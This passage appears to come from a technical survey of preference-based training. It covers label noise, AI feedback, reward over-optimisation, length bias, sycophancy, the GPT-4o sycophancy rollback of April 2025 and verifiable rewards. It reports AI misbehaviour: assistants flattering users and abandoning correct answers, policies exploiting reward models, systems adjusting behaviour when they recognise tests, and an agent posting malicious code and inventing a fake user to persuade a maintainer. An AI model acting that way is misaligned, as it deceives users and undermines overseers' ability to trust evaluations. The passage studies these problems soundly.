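Iterated DPO keeps DPO's simple loss but trains on fresh answers. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, and people, a reward model or another language model choose a better and a worse one. DPO trains the policy on those pairs. The new policy then generates the next set of answers and usually becomes the new reference model. Llama 3's rounds followed much the same pattern, which resembles the batches that Ziegler and colleagues proposed in 2019. Some developers mix answers from their own and other models, as Ai2 did in the preference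 pairs for Tülu 3, which include answers from its own SFT model.

This brings back the need to generate answers, but the process is more convenient. Developers can generate a whole round with fast inference software, then shut it down and train. They don't need a value model, and the reward model and the policy never have to be in memory together.

In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, the model gave safe answers 86.7% of the time after one round of iterated DPO and 99.7% after two. Helpfulness barely improved over four rounds and stayed far below PPO's. A policy can become safe by refusing more requests, so the safety rate alone overstates how close iterated DPO came to PPO.

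The 2025 experiments by Swamy and colleagues are the best later evidence on where the gap comes from. DPO did better when trained on fresh summaries ranked by a reward model than on the recorded comparisons used to train that model. A difference between PPO and DPO cannot explain this result or Tang and colleagues' results, because neither group used PPO.

Training on fresh answers therefore explains more of the gap than the choice of algorithm does, at least for preferences about summaries and conversation. The algorithm may still matter, since PPO beat iterated DPO by eight percentage points on Anthropic's dialogues. But PPO also generated new answers at every step, while iterated DPO did so once per round, and Xu and colleagues had tuned PPO unusually carefully. Their experiments can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the algorithm itself.

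## The quality and supply of preference data

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the preference dataset mattered far more than the algorithm. A dataset can be poor because labelers choose carelessly, share a blind spot or want different things, or because the two answers being compared are too similar for a choice between them to teach a model much.

### What makes a comparison informative

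A preference pair is most useful for training a reward model when people clearly prefer one reply and the model can't yet predict which. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair from Anthropic's public dialogue data in which a person asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the person is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The replies are so similar that a reward model learns almost nothing from the labeler's choice. In another pair, someone asks for a singer's home address, and one reply refuses while the other gives an address. That choice is clear, but a reward model that has seen a few similar pairs can already predict it.

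A wrong label can do harm even when one answer in the pair is obviously better. With the usual loss, each label pushes the reward model with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.95, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.05 and a wrong one with a strength of 0.95, so it takes 19 correct labels to cancel one mistake.

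### How often people agree

The table shows how often two people made the same choice in four early projects. Ziegler and colleagues showed four texts at a time, so guessing would produce 25% agreement, compared with 50% for two answers. The last column corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%. In the 2019 rows, the figure for happy continuations comes before the one for Reddit summaries.

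| Project | Who agreed | Choice | Agreement | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 1 of 4 | 62% / 61% | 49% / 48% |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Researchers with labelers | 1 of 4 | 44% / 38% | 25% / 17% |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Labelers with each other | 1 of 4 | 38% / 46% | 17% / 28% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 1 of 2 | 73% | 46% |
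| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with labelers | 1 of 2 | 77% | 54% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labelers with each other | 1 of 2 | 72.6% | 45% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | 1 of 2 | 63% | 26% |

The 2019 figures come from the appendix of Ziegler and colleagues' paper. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the appendix gives them as the agreement between labelers.

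After the correction, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about as much in 2020 as in 2019. The labelers improved far more, which fits the switch from rushed labelling to slower batches with training and feedback. Anthropic's crowdworkers look more like OpenAI's 2019 labelers. Bai and colleagues selected them by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring agreement, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well.

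Agreement also depends on which answers are being compared. Stiennon and colleagues report a range from about 65%, for the weakest labelers comparing two samples from one reinforcement learning policy, to about 85%, for the best labelers comparing an SFT sample with a human summary. The lower agreement on similar answers is a problem for later rounds of training, when most answers come from a single good policy and are hard to tell apart.

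Asking for one overall verdict also lowers agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% of the time when they had to combine them into a single preference.

### How random errors limit measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen, but those labels contain errors as well. Suppose every pair has a better answer and each labeler independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Then

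chance that two labelers agree = (1 − e)² + e²

For InstructGPT's 72.6%, this gives an error rate of about 16.4%. If a reward model picks the better answer with probability a, its score on such labels is

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Because labelers make errors, even a perfect reward model would match only 83.6% of their labels. InstructGPT's reward models scored 72.4% on the labelers whose data they were trained on, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%. Label errors also make improvements look smaller, since a rise in true accuracy from 80% to 90% adds only 6.7 points to the measured score. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If both groups had the same error rate, that rate would be 24.5% and the highest possible score would be about 75%.

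When Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' errors were independent, as this simple model assumes, agreement would have risen to 78%, so much of the noise in that project seems to have been random. The team still bought only one label for most pairs, because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs.

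Random labeling errors shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers without changing which answer scores higher. If everyone prefers answer A but 16.4% of labels are wrong, the model still scores A higher, but by 1.63 instead of a much larger amount. This may be why filtering helped so little in the 2020 project. Labels that labelers had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others but still worth including, and dropping the workers who agreed least with their colleagues did not help.

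Some preference pairs are more likely to be mislabeled than others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) model the chance of a flipped label as depending on the pair, and adjust DPO to allow for it.

### Disagreement that is not error

When OpenAI's researchers discussed their summary comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Most of their earlier disagreement therefore came from oversights or unclear criteria, although some researchers may just have given in. They had also agreed on what makes a good summary, whereas users of a general assistant have not agreed on what makes a good response.

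Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and nobody makes mistakes. Two labelers chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. From this agreement rate, the formula above would wrongly give an error rate of 40%. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't remove it.

Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. A 60–40 split in favor of short answers over detailed ones corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If the reference model gives both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives short answers 98% of the time. Averaging labels works well for correcting careless labeling, but here it nearly eliminates the detailed answers that 40% of people preferred.

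### Confident answers hide their mistakes

Collecting more labels does not correct errors that most labelers share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific faults in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less.

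The researchers then had language models answer in an assertive or a cautious tone, without telling the crowdworkers, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
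| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders. The pattern is hard to dismiss, although the researchers knew what they were testing for and their sample was fairly small. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they received £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of fault, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. A typical pair therefore took less than three minutes, which is too little time for most people to check two answers properly.

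Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of quality and assertiveness, though good answers may simply sound more confident. Llama 2-Chat was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but one model is weak evidence that RLHF was responsible. Bai and colleagues give more direct evidence about reward models. Their reward model's three most confident mistakes on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all involved an answer that admitted ignorance. The reward model preferred a thorough, sophisticated answer containing misleading information.

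Annotators show other biases, towards length and towards agreement with the user, and a policy can learn to exploit these during training.

### Auditing Anthropic's public dataset

To find bad labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their scores. In about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected reply had a higher average score than the chosen one, even though all ten models had been trained to prefer the chosen one. The estimate from Anthropic's agreement rate was close, at 24.5%, although the two methods make different assumptions.

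To check the result, the team sorted held-out pairs by score gap and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly supported that label, 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs at the bottom of the ranking.

They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the bottom two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the bottom two tenths made that data useful. The top tenth did not give the best model, apparently because its pairs were so easy that the model learned superficial patterns.

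*RLTHF* (2025) took the same approach further, reversing 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% of those in OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. After these changes, DPO improved on the SFT model by more than it did with the original labels. There is good evidence that many of the reversed labels were mistakes, but the method can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual opinion. The ten models learn whatever most labelers prefer, so a labeler who consistently likes terse replies would look careless, and reversing that person's labels would record them as agreeing with the majority.

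### Price and AI feedback

Collecting human comparisons became expensive as datasets grew. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for an overall judgment of two answers. At that rate, the 1.4 million unreleased comparisons collected for Llama 2-Chat would have cost about £425,000 in wages, excluding fees, management and prompt writing.

A capable language model could also grade the answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that having GPT-4o grade the preference data for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000. The data covered 271,000 prompts, so grading several answers to each prompt cost about four cents per prompt.

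Anthropic had introduced AI feedback in 2022, with a method called Constitutional AI, to train a harmless assistant without asking people for tens of thousands of judgments about harmful text. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. In the supervised stage, a model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own replies to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten replies. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of replies, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. People still decided what counted as harmless by writing the principles, which others can read and dispute.

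UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train Zephyr, applied AI feedback to general quality. GPT-4 rated each answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. UltraFeedback did best when Ivison and colleagues compared datasets, but the datasets also had different prompts and answers, so the result can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

AI labels agree with human ones only moderately well. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate of around 65% agreement for GPT-4, though even a perfect judge would match only about 75% of labels as noisy as Anthropic's. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared AI and human labels on Reddit summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement was higher when the model scored each answer separately than when it chose between them directly.

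### People and models working together

Open datasets of human comparisons continued to appear, including Nvidia's HelpSteer3 (2025), which has more than 40,000 comparisons covering general requests, science, programming and several languages. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled a much larger collection, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public sources and keeping 26 million.

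They started with about a million pairs and worked in eight rounds:

1. People labelled a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the final decision was theirs.
2. The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it against the human labels.
3. For each human-labelled pair, the system looked for similar unlabelled ones. It fetched eight if the reward model had got the pair wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 90% confidence.
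4. A group of language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through automatic checks. One check kept a pair if the best reward model's ranking matched its label, and otherwise used the language models to decide. Another used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven tests, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The gain depended on filtering the data. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting data, while 290,000 filtered pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back raised the final average to 88.6.

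In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3. A separate experiment varied what the human labelers had to work with:

| What the labelers had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 |
| The full rules, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

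Each condition used a different set of pairs, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelers is also close to noise. Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial, but their results support this only for people who have good tools and time to use them, not for the quick, unaided choices that made up most earlier preference data.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

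Geng and colleagues argue that the difference between the two answers in each pair matters more than the quality of the preferred answer, which developers had generally assumed should be very good. In a simple demonstration, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on pairs of answers with different numbers of bold headings.

| Training | Average headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
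| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, until it was far past anything in the data.

The same thing happened with general quality. The team started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, which averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. For each prompt, they paired an answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and labelled the larger model's answer as better without looking at either. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. Starting from the same model, DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which had answers from much stronger models and grades from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

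Model size was a decent preference label. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's choices instead gave a score of 62.9. Weak pairs may work because two related models are likely to share many faults. A fault that appears in both answers largely cancels out, so training mostly picks up the ways in which the larger model is better. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model, on the condition that the teachers' errors mostly do not align with the student's.

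Performance rose with the difference in quality between the two answers until they were about 0.55 points apart on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Preferring a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Both answers in those pairs were far better than the student's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both. Training can also go too far, as the 81 headings show, and the loss does not indicate when to stop. These tests mostly measured knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, where a larger model is usually better, but size would be a poor guide to which of two replies is more tactful.

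### Testing reward models

Developers need to know whether new data has improved a reward model before using computation to train a policy. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, tested whether reward models could pick the better of two answers. Scores soon passed 90%, but they also became a poor guide to a reward model's quality. In a comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, one 70-billion-parameter model scored 95.1 on RewardBench but averaged 73.8 across all seven tests, while their own 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 90.3 and averaged 75.2.

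Ai2's RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is harder. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones. A model that ranks the good answer above any single bad one 90% of the time, with independent errors, will succeed on only about 73% of these prompts. Five parts of the test cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and whether an answer stays on topic. The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the reward model must score every correct answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 84.1, with 96.7 on safety but only 66.2 on precise instructions.

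Ai2 found that RewardBench 2 scores predict fairly well how good a reward model will be at picking the best of several answers, but predict the results of PPO less well. Reward models with poor scores led to poor policies, but above a moderate score, further increases improved the policy little. A high-scoring reward model could still do badly if it came from a different base model than the policy. Ivison and colleagues had likewise found that a much better reward model improved the policy only slightly. A good RewardBench 2 score is therefore a reason to try a reward model, but the model still needs to be tested in training.

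### Human and AI labels in 2026

For simple labelling tasks, AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four small models to detect hate speech on TikTok. Three of the four performed better when trained on about 25,000 AI labels, which cost $29, than on human labels that cost $316. But the models trained on AI labels were more than 90% confident in 11% to 39% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for the models trained on human labels. A human reviewer who is sent only uncertain cases would miss these high-confidence errors.

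*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared AI and human preferences between corrections of ungrammatical text. When three AI judges were unanimous, their choice matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority matched it 57.9% of the time, not much better than guessing. Human annotators also preferred a full rewrite to a lighter correction more often than the AI judges did, but there were so few such pairs that the difference may be due to chance. These results suggest using AI judges for pairs on which they are unanimous and human annotators for the rest.

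Preference training can also work with few human labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 1% of the human labels in a set of 50,000 comparisons from Anthropic, and trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations to predict the rest. With IPO, human judges preferred the policy trained on the predicted labels to one trained on all the human labels, but with DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, the policy trained on all the human labels did better.

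People remain most useful where models have little basis for judgment. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert names healthcare and law as areas that still need human data, although he is discussing example answers for SFT rather than preference data. Privacy is another such area, because whether an assistant may share information depends on who is asking and why. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), two to six people compared the answers to each training prompt, marked whether each answer leaked something sensitive or left out something the task required, and explained their choice in writing. Ziegler's team had suggested a similar approach in 2019, because two people who disagree about which summary is best may still agree on what is wrong with each.

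## Over-optimisation of the reward model, 2020 to 2026

Better data makes a reward model more accurate, but training a policy against it still favours answers that it overrates. Suppose a policy generates 16 answers to a prompt, and their true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores each answer as its quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The errors average about zero across all the answers, but the highest-scoring answer usually has a positive error as well as good quality. On average, it scores 2.5 points above the mean, of which 1.25 are quality and 1.25 are error. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers averages 4.6 points above the mean, and half of that is still error.

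Random errors like these account for half of the apparent gain, but they don't make the chosen answers worse. Quality falls when training moves the policy towards answers unlike any that people have judged, where the reward model's errors can be large and all in one direction. The GPT-2 policy that wrote "These These These" was an extreme case. Researchers call this fall in quality over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

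In their 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers preferred them less and less often while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model, compared with 18 for the project's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when the team selected summaries by ROUGE score than when they used the learned reward.

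### Curves from a simulated judge

Mapping this rise and fall in detail would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead of people. They chose InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured the results with the gold model.

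Two formulas fit the gold scores well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly it then declines. For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The table applies these formulas to illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, using KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

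| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

When a reward model picks the best of n answers, most of the benefit comes from the first 16. Picking from 60,000 gives a result about as good as picking from four. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

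With reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = a/b − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller b but nearly the same a. For example, with a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1.

More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought an improvement that training four times on the same ones did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

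Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the amount of preference data to the scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

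In all of these experiments, a model judges the outputs in place of people. The results therefore cover the gap between the proxy reward model and this judge, but not cases where the judge is wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

### Longer answers

Bias toward length is the easiest of these errors to measure. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. When the improved version was also shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

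In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets, sorted the answers into groups of similar length, and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. They measured win rates using language models that simulate human annotators.

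| | WebGPT questions | Stack Exchange questions | Synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On these datasets, training on a learned reward did no better than training on length alone. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time on the WebGPT questions, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevents padding and repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

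None of their remedies worked on all three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty's coefficient cut the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, but these answers lost to those from ordinary PPO 55% of the time. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the reward model's preference for length, but cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Data augmentation did better, roughly halving the correlation with length on WebGPT without reducing accuracy. In the 2024 work on DPO-like methods, a length correction changed the balance between win rate and divergence, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

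### Flattery

An assistant is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. The assistants also gave more favourable feedback on a poem or an argument if the user said they liked it.

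To see whether human preferences were responsible, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which reply people had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness, so optimising against the reward model used for Claude 2 made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common.

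Preference data therefore contributes to sycophancy, but later work shows that it isn't the only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models through SFT and DPO to the final release. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user merely objected, however, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version abandoned them more often than base models did. Since this includes versions with only SFT, training on comparisons isn't necessary to produce this behaviour, though it may strengthen it. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions were multiple choice.

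Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy by counting changed answers or flattering feedback, without asking whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

### Less variety and misplaced confidence

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF models did better than SFT models on prompts unlike those in training, but their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. Later surveys and experiments treat this loss of variety as well established. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists it among the method's limitations, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) links it to models becoming harder to steer towards other perspectives through the prompt.

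Much of this loss would occur even with a perfect reward model, as in the earlier case where a 60–40 split among users became 98–2 in the policy. Some researchers have therefore changed the training objective. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), for example, makes variety part of the reward.

The same sharpening can damage calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it much less so. The formula for the optimal policy suggests one reason. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the reward model scores the first answer one point higher. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first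 answer more than 99.99%. The top answer is unchanged, but its probability no longer indicates how likely it is to be right. Yao, Parihar and colleagues cite several later studies with the same result and describe post-trained models as known to be overconfident.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. This version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

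In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The GPT‑4o update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the updated model in some cases endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger or urged them to act on impulse.

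Before its release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers at the time.

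The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user trials look good
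- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try models early
- revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem. Developers have since used a post-training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to a document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

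### Approval and help

Some critics think these symptoms arise from a deeper fault in RLHF, that it rewards whatever people approve of, whether or not it helps them. Casper and colleagues made the broadest case in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They sorted the problems into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy, and separated those that better RLHF could solve from those that need another method. The problems that need another method include people's inability to judge work too difficult for them.

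Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on games and robots, made a similar argument in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it trains a system to get a high score and not to help. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator wants. If so, good test results are weaker evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as telling the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

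His main example was a Claude agent that, during a safety evaluation, posted malicious code to complete a task and then invented a second user to persuade the code's maintainer to accept it. The agent was trying to complete a task, not win a person's approval, so the case is stronger evidence about training for high scores in general than about training on human preferences.

Developers can limit over-optimisation by restricting how far the policy moves, either with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that both methods gave the same gold reward at the same KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle sooner, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings. With either method, developers need human judgments or another independent test to find where quality peaks. Some also keep the preference stage short and run it last.

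Another approach is to average the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. In the example with 16 answers, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.58. But models trained on the same comparisons share many errors, such as overrating long answers or confident mistakes, and averaging does not remove these.

Fresh labels on the current policy's answers address the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

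gain in gold reward = b × d × log k

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, using two rounds instead of one would raise the reward from 1.8 to 3.0 at the distance where a single round peaks. This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

All of these remedies bring the policy closer to what the labelers would choose. They don't correct flattery or errors that the labelers approve of, so the objection from Casper and Christiano still applies. Correcting those problems requires either helping labelers judge, as search engines and AI assistants did in the Skywork project, or using a reward that doesn't depend on labelers' opinions.

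The argument for using RLHF despite its flaws is that they have so far been tolerable. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, and it made up fewer facts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned", though many kinds of training contributed to that, and he remained very worried about later models. According to the summary of Christiano's position in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

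## The rise of verifiable rewards from 2024

When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can easily compute a reward without relying on anyone's opinion. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against tests. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) called training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier work had used the idea only for mathematics, but the Ai2 team made it one stage in training a general assistant. Two years later, reinforcement learning took more GPU time than pretraining for some models, and most of it no longer used human preferences.

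### What a check can reward

RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function, v:

average v − β × KL(policy, reference), where v = 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other

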